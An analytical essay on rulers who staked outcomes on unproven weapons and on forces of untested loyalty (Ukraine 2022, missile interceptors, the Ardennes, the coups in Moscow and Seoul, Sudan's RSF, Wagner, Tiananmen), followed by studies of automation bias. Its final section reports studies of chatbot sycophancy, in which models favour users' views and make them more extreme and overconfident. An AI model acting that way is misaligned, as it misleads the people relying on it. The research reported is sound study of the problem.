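Vladimir Putin risked far more on weapons and forces with a short record when he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. After performing poorly against Georgia in 2008, Russia had spent more than a decade reorganising and re-equipping its army. In December 2021 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu told Putin that 71% of the armed forces' equipment was modern, and 89% of the nuclear forces' was. These percentages measured what Russia had bought, not how well it worked or whether the troops could use it.

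Shoigu said in 2021 that Russia had tested more than 320 types of weapon in Syria, where it had been fighting since 2015. But its opponents there had no air force and few means of shooting down aircraft or missiles, and Russia never had to move a large army across the country. Even so, American officials said in October 2015 that several cruise missiles Russia had fired at Syria from the Caspian Sea had crashed in Iran. Russia denied this.

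Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, William Burns, the director of the CIA, told Congress that Putin had been confident that he had modernised his army and that it could win quickly with few losses. Putin had also thought that Ukraine was weak and easy to intimidate. This is an intelligence chief's judgment of an enemy, so it deserves some caution, but Russia's invasion plan supports it. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in late 2022 that Russia had meant to overrun Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August.

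At least one Russian expert had publicly predicted trouble. Three weeks before the invasion, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok wrote in a Moscow military weekly that a single powerful missile strike would not bring down Ukraine. He pointed out that Russia had only hundreds of its best missiles, that Ukraine was about the size of France, and that Ukrainians would not welcome the Russian army with flowers. It is unknown whether anyone showed Putin the article, and his officials had good reason to keep such warnings from him.

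A month into the war, three American officials told Reuters that some types of Russian precision-guided missile were failing up to 60% of the time. One said that between 20% and 60% of air-launched cruise missiles failed, depending on the day. The officials counted both missiles that failed to launch and missiles that hit their targets but did not explode. They gave no evidence that outsiders could check, and the United States was supporting Ukraine. If they were right, on days when 60% of missiles failed, Russia would have needed 225 missiles to get as many successful strikes as 100 missiles with a 10% failure rate.

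Unreliable missiles made the invasion harder, but they probably did not decide the outcome of its first month. Russia sent too few troops for a country of Ukraine's size and told many of them about the invasion only hours beforehand. Its columns ran short of fuel on the roads to Kyiv. Most importantly, the Ukrainian government stayed in the capital and its army fought, and by early April the Russians had retreated from the region. The plan depended on Ukraine collapsing, so Putin's worst mistake was overestimating how well the invasion would coerce Ukraine. Most of his soldiers crossed the border when ordered, although the Wagner Group, a mercenary force, mutinied the following year.

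Putin showed less sign of desperation than Germany's leaders did in 1917. Nobody was about to overthrow him, and a constitutional change in 2020 allowed him to stay in office until 2036. He may have feared that Ukraine would become harder to defeat as it acquired more Western weapons. In Fearon's terms, that would be a reason to attack sooner even for a ruler who judged his chances accurately. But it does not explain why Putin planned for a ten-day campaign.

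### A 97% missile defence

In October 2017, when North Korea was testing long-range missiles, President Donald Trump told Sean Hannity of Fox News that American interceptors could knock out an incoming missile 97% of the time. He added that firing two interceptors was sure to destroy it.

The interceptors that protect American cities from long-range missiles sit in silos in Alaska and California. Each one releases a device meant to collide with the enemy warhead in space. Between 1999 and the time of Trump's interview, the military had tried this 18 times and succeeded in 10, a rate of 56%. The tests were also easier than a real attack, because crews knew what sort of target to expect and roughly when it would appear.

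The 97% figure probably came from a calculation about firing several interceptors at one missile. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting, and their failures are independent of one another, then the chance that at least one of four will hit is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but Trump applied the result to a single shot. The calculation also assumes that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others, which is much harder to justify. Four interceptors of the same design share parts, software and radar data, so a faulty component that makes one miss may well make all of them miss.

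Suppose that each interceptor still has a 60% chance of hitting, but that half of all failures come from one shared fault that disables every shot. The shared fault is then present 20% of the time, and all four interceptors miss. In the other 80% of cases the fault is absent, and each interceptor must have a 75% chance of hitting, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The chance that at least one of the four will hit is

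0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 80%.

| Interceptors fired | Independent failures | Half of failures from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% |

The chance that the warhead gets through four interceptors rises from about 3% to about 20%. Firing more interceptors hardly helps, because the shared fault would affect them too. A president deciding whether to risk war with North Korea might reasonably treat a 3% chance of losing a city very differently from a 20% chance.

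The first row of the table is the same in both columns, so testing one interceptor at a time cannot show which column is right. In 2017 the military had never fired two of these interceptors at the same target, and it first did so in March 2019. Shared faults were a real possibility. A new model of the interceptor failed both of its tests in 2010. After the second failure, engineers found that vibration was disrupting its guidance, and the military stopped accepting deliveries. The model did not hit a target until June 2014, although some interceptors of this type were already in their silos. V-2s also shared a design fault, a tendency to break up on the way down.

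This example assumes that shared faults cause half of failures. The test record doesn't establish the true share, and nobody outside the programme knows it. The estimate depends heavily on that share. If shared faults caused only a tenth of failures, four interceptors would succeed about 94% of the time.

If Trump believed what he said, he misjudged the technology's reliability, but he may have been trying to reassure the public or impress North Korea. He had threatened the country with "fire and fury" that August, but he did not attack it, and he met its leader the following June. There is no evidence that he made either decision because of the 97% figure, and nothing about his position suggests desperation.

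### The bet that paid: the Ardennes in 1940

Rulers who rely on unproven methods sometimes succeed. In May 1940 Hitler committed his best forces to an attack that many of his own generals thought would fail, and he defeated France in six weeks.

The German army first planned to attack mainly through the lowlands of Belgium, as the French and British expected. General Erich von Manstein proposed sending most of the tanks further south instead, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The tanks would cross the river Meuse around Sedan and drive to the English Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. Hitler heard Manstein's case in February 1940 and adopted the idea.

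The tanks were only partly proven. They had helped defeat Poland in 1939, but Poland had a much weaker army than France. No one had moved so many vehicles through terrain like the Ardennes, or sent tanks so far ahead of the infantry who normally protected them.

Opposition had begun before the plan took shape. The army's leaders thought any early attack on France would be reckless, and some of them discussed a coup. Neufeld recounts that General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, took a pistol to his meetings with Hitler but never used it. When General Heinz Guderian, a tank commander, suggested in a war game that February that his tanks could cross the Meuse on the fifth day, Halder called the idea senseless. General Fedor von Bock, who commanded the armies in the north, complained that the plan crammed the tanks onto a few mountain roads as if the Allies had no aircraft. He also doubted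 that the French would watch idly as a long German column passed in front of them.

Halder came to support the plan without being sure it would succeed. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser records in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Halder wrote he would stand by it even if it had only a 10% chance, because nothing else could destroy the enemy. If he meant this literally, he was gambling because his alternative was very poor. Halder and Hitler both feared a long war against richer opponents, much as Holtzendorff had in 1916.

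The attack began on 10 May. Some 41,000 vehicles, including more than 1,200 tanks, squeezed onto four routes, and the traffic jams stretched back towards the Rhine. A determined air attack might have wrecked the whole force, but the Allies were slow to believe reports of the columns, even though a French general had shown in a 1938 map exercise that the Germans could reach the Meuse in about sixty hours. German troops crossed the river on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

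The victory in the Ardennes counts against the generals who thought the plan hopeless, but it does not prove that Hitler had judged the odds correctly or that success was close to certain. If a 10% chance and a 60% chance of success had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the victory made the higher figure six times as likely as the lower one. With a little more French reconnaissance and a few more bombers in the right place, the attack might have failed, as the U-boats did.

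Hitler seems to have been uncertain once the attack was under way. On 17 May Halder noted in his diary that Hitler was terribly nervous and frightened by his own success. His confidence grew after the victory. Albert Speer, later his armaments minister, recalled hearing him tell a general that a war against the Soviet Union would be child's play by comparison. He was wrong about that, and also wrong to expect Britain to come to terms once France had fallen.

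The success was also partly due to disobedience. Hitler and several senior generals wanted the tanks to stop on 17 May so that the infantry could catch up and protect their flank. Guderian offered his resignation in protest, received permission to carry out a "reconnaissance in force", and used that permission to keep most of his corps moving towards the sea.

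## Case histories of rulers who relied on forces of unproven loyalty

Guderian disobeyed because he wanted to win his superiors' war faster. Rulers have more to fear from a force that obeys for years and then refuses orders or changes sides when their power depends on its loyalty.

Past obedience is weak evidence of how a force will behave at such a moment. Suppose a ruler thinks a general is equally likely to be a man who obeys every order or one who obeys every order except to fire on a crowd of his own citizens. The general then carries out 100 ordinary orders. Either kind of man would have done so, so the ruler should still put the chance that he will fire at 50%. If the ruler instead treats the 100 orders like 100 successful missile launches, the rule applied earlier to the V-2 gives (100 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 99%.

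An order that every loyal general would obey but some disloyal ones would refuse is a better test of loyalty than any number of orders that both kinds would obey. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that his general is loyal, and half of disloyal generals would refuse a particular order. If the general obeys it, the ruler should raise his estimate to 67%.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, two days before the planned signing of a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics much more power. The plotters included Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, went to its parliament building, known as the White House, and called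 for resistance. Crowds gathered to defend the building.

At first the army seemed obedient. No general is known to have objected when Yazov told the high command about the state of emergency, and tanks rolled into Moscow as he ordered. But Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, later said that Yazov had allowed no questions, and that he himself had not felt safe sharing his unease with anyone there. Yazov could therefore learn little about the generals' loyalty from their silence.

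The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991 Grozny in 1995* describes the plan to storm Moscow's White House. Paratroopers would force corridors through the crowd and storm the entrances, and then Alpha, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit, would clear the building room by room.

Alpha had carried out similar assaults before. Its men helped storm the Afghan president's palace in 1979, and in January 1991 they and a force of paratroopers seized the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where 14 civilians died. Kryuchkov could reasonably have inferred from this that Alpha would attack civilians if ordered to. But after Vilnius, Gorbachev said he had not known about the attack in advance, which left the men who carried it out to take the blame. Alpha's officers therefore had a reason to refuse the next such order, especially from plotters whose own authority was in doubt.

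Alpha's officers did refuse, although accounts differ on how. In Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, Yeltsin describes about 20 Alpha commanders refusing one by one under threat of court martial and execution, to the complete surprise of the KGB's leaders. The Irish Times' *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin* reports that Kryuchkov told Viktor Karpukhin, Alpha's commander, that the fate of the country depended on him, and gave him command of 15,000 troops. Some of Karpukhin's officers said that he meant to obey at first. Karpukhin maintained that his men could have taken the building in under 30 minutes, but with great loss of life. If he was right, the plotters misjudged Alpha's obedience but not its ability.

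Pavel Grachev, the head of the airborne forces, kept both sides hopeful. According to The Moscow Times (2011), when a battalion of his paratroopers reached the White House, the plotters heard that it had taken control of the building, while Grachev told Yeltsin he had sent it to protect him. Grachev later claimed that he and his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of 19 August. But the next day he attended a meeting that planned the assault and, by his own testimony, kept his doubts about the idea to himself. Yeltsin later made him defence minister, so Grachev had good reason to emphasise the refusal.

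The Moscow Times (2019) overstates disobedience in the army when it repeats the usual explanation that the attack stopped largely because too many commanders refused to carry out orders. Most army commanders never had to choose between shooting and refusing. They were willing to move troops into the city but very reluctant to use them, and only a few tanks changed sides. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the night of 20 August, and Yazov, whose deputy had reported on the size of the crowd, ordered the troops to halt. Yazov himself had lost heart by morning.

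Kryuchkov may have had a warning available inside the KGB. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2016) describes a view there that the country had to change but that force would not work. Kryuchkov would have learned more from asking why his officers believed this than from reviewing Alpha's past missions.

The army's refusal to attack the White House, Russia's parliament building, during the failed coup of 1991 was also a poor guide to its later behavior. In October 1993, Yeltsin ordered the army to attack the same building after parliament defied his decree dissolving it. Grachev hesitated, then obeyed. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled a tank firing six inert shells at the White House.

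### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The opposition controlled the Assembly, which could end martial law by majority vote and did so at 01:02, about two and a half hours after his declaration.

Yoon may have had unusually encouraging evidence of his forces' loyalty. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction for covertly sending drones to Pyongyang around October 2024 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Prosecutors accused him of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to trash-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south. If the court was right, Yoon had seen soldiers carry out a secret and improper order about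 two months before he declared martial law. But those soldiers were acting against an enemy state, and may not have known why he wanted the flights.

Yoon may also have been warned. Yeo In-hyung, who headed the military's Defense Counterintelligence Command, testified that Yoon talked about emergency powers at a dinner in May or June 2024. Yeo said he knelt and told Yoon that martial law was impossible in practice (Lim, 2025, *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses*). In September 2026, Yeo claimed that the senior commanders had all opposed it (Financial News, 2026, *Yeo In-hyung*).

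Yeo said this while on trial, and it suited his defence. The court found that he had discussed detailed plans with Yoon beforehand, and that events that night largely matched his notes. Financial News (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege his command drew up a document to block the promotion of generals who opposed martial law. If they are right, the planners knew that loyalty might be a problem and tried to solve it by choosing the right generals, which would have done little to ensure the loyalty of the colonels and sergeants who had to enter the building.

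Most of the troops went where their commanders sent them. China Daily (2025) reports that Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, told the Constitutional Court he had no chance to consider whether the order to go to parliament was legal. He took it as an order from his commander in chief.

Yoon's orders then became harder to obey. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Army Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon told him by secure phone to break down the door if necessary and drag the lawmakers out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Jonggeun Testifies in Yoon's Insurrection Trial*. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports that an aide to Lee recalled similar calls, in which Yoon wanted four soldiers to carry each lawmaker out and told Lee's men to shoot their way through the door if they had to. Lee first told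 investigators much the same, but later testified that Yoon had not meant lawmakers.

Accounts differ on how far down these orders travelled. Kwak said days later that he had not relayed the order, knowing this was insubordination, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024). The Korea Times (2024) reports that he stopped his troops from going further into the building only after field commanders told him they could not proceed. But Asia Business Daily reports that Kim Hyung-ki, a battalion commander under Kwak, testified that his brigade commander had told him to break down the door and drag people out on the president's orders. Some version of the order had therefore reached Kim, but his men did not carry it out.

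Other officers slowed the operation without openly defying anyone. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), by a law professor at Seoul National University, collects several examples. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters through because nobody would clearly tell him the purpose of the flight. The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late, which gave lawmakers time to reach the chamber. When Yeo ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his own legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. These officers could hinder the president without fighting his forces, just by applying the usual rules when he needed people to ignore them.

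Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case shows how hard it can be to tell slow obedience from refusal. Cho became famous for telling his reinforcements not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly's island, after he was ordered to bring out lawmakers. One team of special prosecutors decided not to charge him because it judged his response passive or a refusal. A second team indicted him in August 2026 for his part in deploying the troops, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business reports evidence that he told units at the bridge to leave their guns and blank rounds in the vehicles and take batons. He may have been trying to avoid bloodshed, preparing to remove lawmakers without shooting them, or both.

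The senior commanders' conduct was mixed too, since they sent the troops and then limited what the troops could do. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 a Seoul court gave five of them prison sentences ranging from nine years for Kwak to 18 for Yeo. According to a Korean report of the verdict, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026), the judges gave Lee some credit for ordering his soldiers to go unarmed. But they attributed the lack of direct force to passive field commanders and soldiers and to resistance from citizens. They also credited the army chief of staff, Park An-su, with forbidding the special forces to use stun guns and blanks.

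Chun In-bum, a retired special forces commander, told NPR that the planners had failed to see that these professionals were "democratically trained citizen soldiers". His explanation fits the testimony well. But the vote came so quickly that nobody knows how the same soldiers would have behaved after a day of repeated orders.

In January 2025, Yoon's presidential guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him. When investigators returned less than two weeks later with many more police, most of the guards stood aside, although the order to protect him had not changed. By then the guards could see that he was losing and that they might go to prison for helping him.

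In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). Prosecutors again sought the death penalty on appeal, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*). In a separate case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term in July 2026, partly because he had used his guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In the drone case, the appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23.

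### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The soldiers in Moscow and Seoul had served their states before the men who gave the extraordinary orders came to power. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 to 2019, built up his own force. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from militias that had fought for it in the western region of Darfur. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the RSF. A 2017 law placed the force under Bashir's direct command, which gave him a counterweight to the regular army and the intelligence service.

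The RSF had burned villages in Darfur for Bashir, and in September 2013 it had helped suppress protests in the capital, Khartoum, during which security forces killed well over a hundred people. Unlike Kryuchkov, Bashir had little reason to fear that his men would be too squeamish to fire on civilians.

In December 2018, protests against Bashir's rule spread across the country, and the following April a huge crowd camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum. On 11 April the generals removed Bashir, and Hemedti joined them. Reuters later reported that Bashir's intelligence chief had assured him the night before that the protest was no threat. Hemedti said he had refused to use force against the crowd, but he had a motive to say so, because he soon became deputy head of the military council that replaced Bashir.

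It is also hard to believe that he had a moral objection to shooting demonstrators. The RSF was unwilling to fall with Bashir, but on 3 June, less than two months later, its fighters led an attack on the same protest camp, killing more than 100 people, according to doctors close to the protesters.

Bashir mistook evidence of the militia's brutality for evidence of its loyalty. Its record of burning villages showed only that it would do so for pay. By 2019 its commander, Hemedti, no longer depended on Bashir for income, because he also earned money from gold mining and from sending fighters to Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bashir had received a specific warning around 2007, when Hemedti turned his militia against the government for several months in a dispute over pay and status, then came back when it offered him better terms. The generals who replaced Bashir also trusted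 Hemedti too far, and in April 2023 his RSF and the army went to war with each other.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

Vladimir Putin had even more recent evidence of service from Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner Group, which had fought for Russia in Ukraine and Syria and supported Russian interests in several African countries. In May 2023 it captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut after months of fighting in which thousands of its men died, many of them recruits from Russian prisons. The battle was a severe test of Wagner's willingness to carry out dangerous orders.

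On 10 June the defence ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Putin backed the demand a few days later, but Prigozhin refused. On the night of 23 June he accused the army of attacking his camps, and the next morning his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don that helped to run the war. A column drove towards Moscow and shot down several Russian aircraft on the way. That evening Prigozhin turned it back under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

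Wagner's men had been willing to die for Russia's aims in Ukraine, but Putin could not infer from this that their leader would give up his army when told to. Prigozhin's interests had matched the state's in Bakhmut, but the order of 10 June brought them into conflict. Putin should have been able to see this by asking what Prigozhin would lose by obeying.

Prigozhin had given plenty of warning. For months he had publicly cursed the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, accusing them of denying his men ammunition. In early May he had also threatened to pull Wagner out of Bakhmut, but then stayed. Putin may have concluded that Prigozhin would make threats but do his duty in the end. Viktor Zolotov, the head of Russia's National Guard, said afterwards that the authorities had learned of the coming mutiny from leaks, but if they had, their lack of preparation is surprising.

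A ruler can lose a city to a small mutiny if his other soldiers wait to see who wins. Few of Putin's regular forces joined Prigozhin, but few on the ground tried to stop him either, and his men took the Rostov headquarters almost without a fight.

### Beijing, June 1989

China's leaders also misjudged a trusted commander, but the army still carried out their order. In May 1989 the leaders decided to impose martial law after students demanding political reform had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks. Major General Xu Qinxian, a soldier since 1950, commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force stationed about 90 miles from the capital. On 18 May his superiors told him to contribute about 15,000 armed troops to an initial force of 50,000.

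A video of Xu's secret 1990 trial leaked in 2025. *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, in The New York Times, reports that two historians of the protests had no reason to doubt the video. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English version of the proceedings. Xu testified that he had asked what the "other weapons" in his orders were and learned that they included heavy machine guns. He told his superiors that this was a political movement and needed mainly a political solution. He said that battle lines are clear in war, but here good and bad people, and soldiers and civilians, would all be mixed together. He also said that the leaders had appointed him and could dismiss him.

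He explained that he was willing to fight but did not regard this as fighting, which is why his superiors had learned so little from his nearly 40 years of service.

But Xu did not stop his army. After his superiors criticised him, he telephoned the order to the 38th's political commissar and left others to decide who would command. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order even though he would not take part himself. He was defending himself at trial, and the prosecutor replied that he had passed the order on only under pressure. Either way, the leaders kept his 15,000 soldiers even though they lost the general. *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* reports that Xu received a fairly lenient sentence of five years in prison.

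NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* reports that Xu's refusal surprised Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, and Yang Shangkun, its president. NTD is hostile to the Chinese government, but the claim is plausible because leaders who expected Xu to refuse would probably not have chosen him.

The first attempt to enter Beijing failed when crowds surrounded the trucks on 20 May, and the troops withdrew to the outskirts. The leadership then spent two weeks gathering a much larger force from at least ten armies around the country. On the night of 3 June these troops shot their way into the city, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. The 38th Group Army, under a new commander, did some of the worst shooting.

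Even then, several units failed to carry out their orders. The 28th Group Army stopped when it met angry crowds on the western side of the city, and its soldiers abandoned dozens of vehicles. A division commander in the 39th Group Army reportedly avoided his orders by pretending his radio was broken. These failures did not save the protesters, because other troops had already reached the square.

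### Whether hedging made the difference

Deng and Yang succeeded partly because their plan could still work if they had misjudged any one commander. They do not seem to have judged loyalty better than Kryuchkov did.

Both plans used more than one force, but the forces depended on each other in different ways. In Moscow, the paratroopers had to open a path before Alpha could clear the building, so a refusal by either would stop the attack. In Beijing, columns advanced from several directions, and the leaders needed only some of them to get through. Suppose a ruler has three forces, and each decides independently whether to obey.

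| Chance that each force obeys | Chance of success if all three must obey | Chance of success if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 88% |
| 70% | 34% | 97% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

A ruler with three forces of doubtful loyalty and a plan that can succeed even if some of them desert has a better chance than a ruler with three trusted forces and a plan that needs them all. A ruler with the first kind of plan can therefore judge loyalty poorly and still succeed.

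The table assumes independence, which is as doubtful for soldiers as it was for missile interceptors. Yoon used police and troops from several commands, and nearly all of them held back from using force on lawmakers. They had grown up in the same democracy, and could all see on their phones that the Assembly was about to vote. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that he had advised Yoon to mobilise up to 60,000 soldiers but Yoon sent only a small number, according to China Daily. The claim helps the defence, because a small force makes the operation look less like an attempt to shut down parliament. Even if Kim did give that advice, following it might not have helped much, because the extra soldiers would have had the same reasons to hesitate, though a larger force might have sealed off the building before the lawmakers arrived.

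China's leaders could make refusals more independent of one another by bringing in armies from distant provinces, whose soldiers had spent less time among Beijing's crowds. They also had advantages unrelated to hedging. They faced no rival president like Yeltsin, who stood on a tank outside a rival seat of government, and soldiers had good reason to expect that Deng would still be in charge the following week. The leadership also had two weeks to replace Xu and learn from its first failure, while Yoon had less than three hours. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

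Hedging with a second force can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Bashir built up the RSF to protect himself from his army, which worked only while the two were rivals. Once their leaders agreed that he had to go, he faced two armed forces instead of one. Putin tolerated a private army, which gave Prigozhin the tanks he sent towards Moscow. A force strong enough to stop a coup can also join one, so it protects the ruler only if it has its own reasons to want him to survive.

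Judging loyalty better would still have helped these rulers, but they would have needed evidence other than a record of service. They could have asked what the people who received the new order would lose by it, and what had happened to those who obeyed the last one like it. It was already known that Alpha's officers remembered the aftermath of Vilnius, that Hemedti had his own income, and that Prigozhin stood to lose his company.

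Asking the soldiers directly is much harder, because a ruler who asks a colonel whether he would arrest members of parliament reveals the plan. The ruler also cannot rehearse the operation in his own capital, whereas an AI developer can at least stage a forbidden order in a simulation and watch the response. Yeo testified that none of the soldiers had known martial law was coming. If so, the officers who had to carry out Yoon's orders didn't consider whether they would obey until they were already on their way.

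## Experiments on how people judge AI systems

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to faults in the automatic identification system and partly to the crews' practice of leaving decisions to it. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

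### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They played five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds. In most of the real rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer.

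The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and whether the advice was right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to come closer to the right level of trust. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% near the average score and fell to 16% at the highest. Most people know little about AI, so the typical participant was among the most likely to change an answer after AI advice.

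Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but changing an answer is not necessarily an error, because about half the advice was right. Their appendix has better evidence, because it shows how often the changes were improvements. When people who had done badly during practice changed an answer after advice from an algorithm or analyst, the change was an improvement about half the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Knowing about AI therefore seems to help people tell good advice from bad. However, the sample included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

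How often people changed their answers after AI advice also depended on their skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The best performers changed their answers about 20% of the time when the algorithm was well tested and 16% when it was still in testing, while weak performers did so at nearly the same rate for both. Leaders who cannot judge a missile's guidance system themselves resemble the weak performers.

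### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| When the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
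| When the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| When the adviser was an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| When the adviser was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They paid attention to whether the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly did, and neither group cared much whether the adviser was human. The paper's summary statistics give somewhat different overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures.

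Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

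Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the 45% is probably far too high. Each participant played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the 702 members of the public should have received AI advice in about

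702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

easier rounds. The percentages for the public are based on 1,592 rounds, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who keeps a correct answer after an algorithm confirms it has not rejected anything.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI helped, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the participant's. When the two disagree, the adviser is right 79% of the time if the participant is a typical member of the public, but only 54% of the time for a typical cadet. The public therefore had better reason to change their answers when an adviser disagreed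 with them.

The gap in errors remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. But the cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. A background in AI did not predict errors in this smaller sample, so the study gives little direct support to the idea that education in AI caused the gap.

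### Taking the testers' word for it

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of good judgment. It usually would be outside the laboratory, since engineers find and fix faults by testing. But the cadets had only the researchers' word that an adviser was well tested. An "extensively" tested adviser was no more accurate than one still in testing, because the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. Rulers often depend on someone else's word too, as Putin did on Shoigu's figures for modern equipment.

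A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After a long run of good advice, people have less reason to check, so they are more likely to miss the occasional mistake.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

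In the aircraft task, the advisers' advice did not depend on what the participant thought. Chatbots often lean toward the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed subjects such as gun control with a chatbot. Chatbots instructed to affirm participants' views made them more extreme and more certain, while chatbots instructed to challenge those views made them less so. People who talked to the affirming chatbots also became more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants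 saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, in which some chatbots offered facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the greater certainty, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A ruler who despises flatterers could therefore still become overconfident if his advisers select the facts he hears. But the finding about certainty applies mainly to chatbots with special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje's team found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

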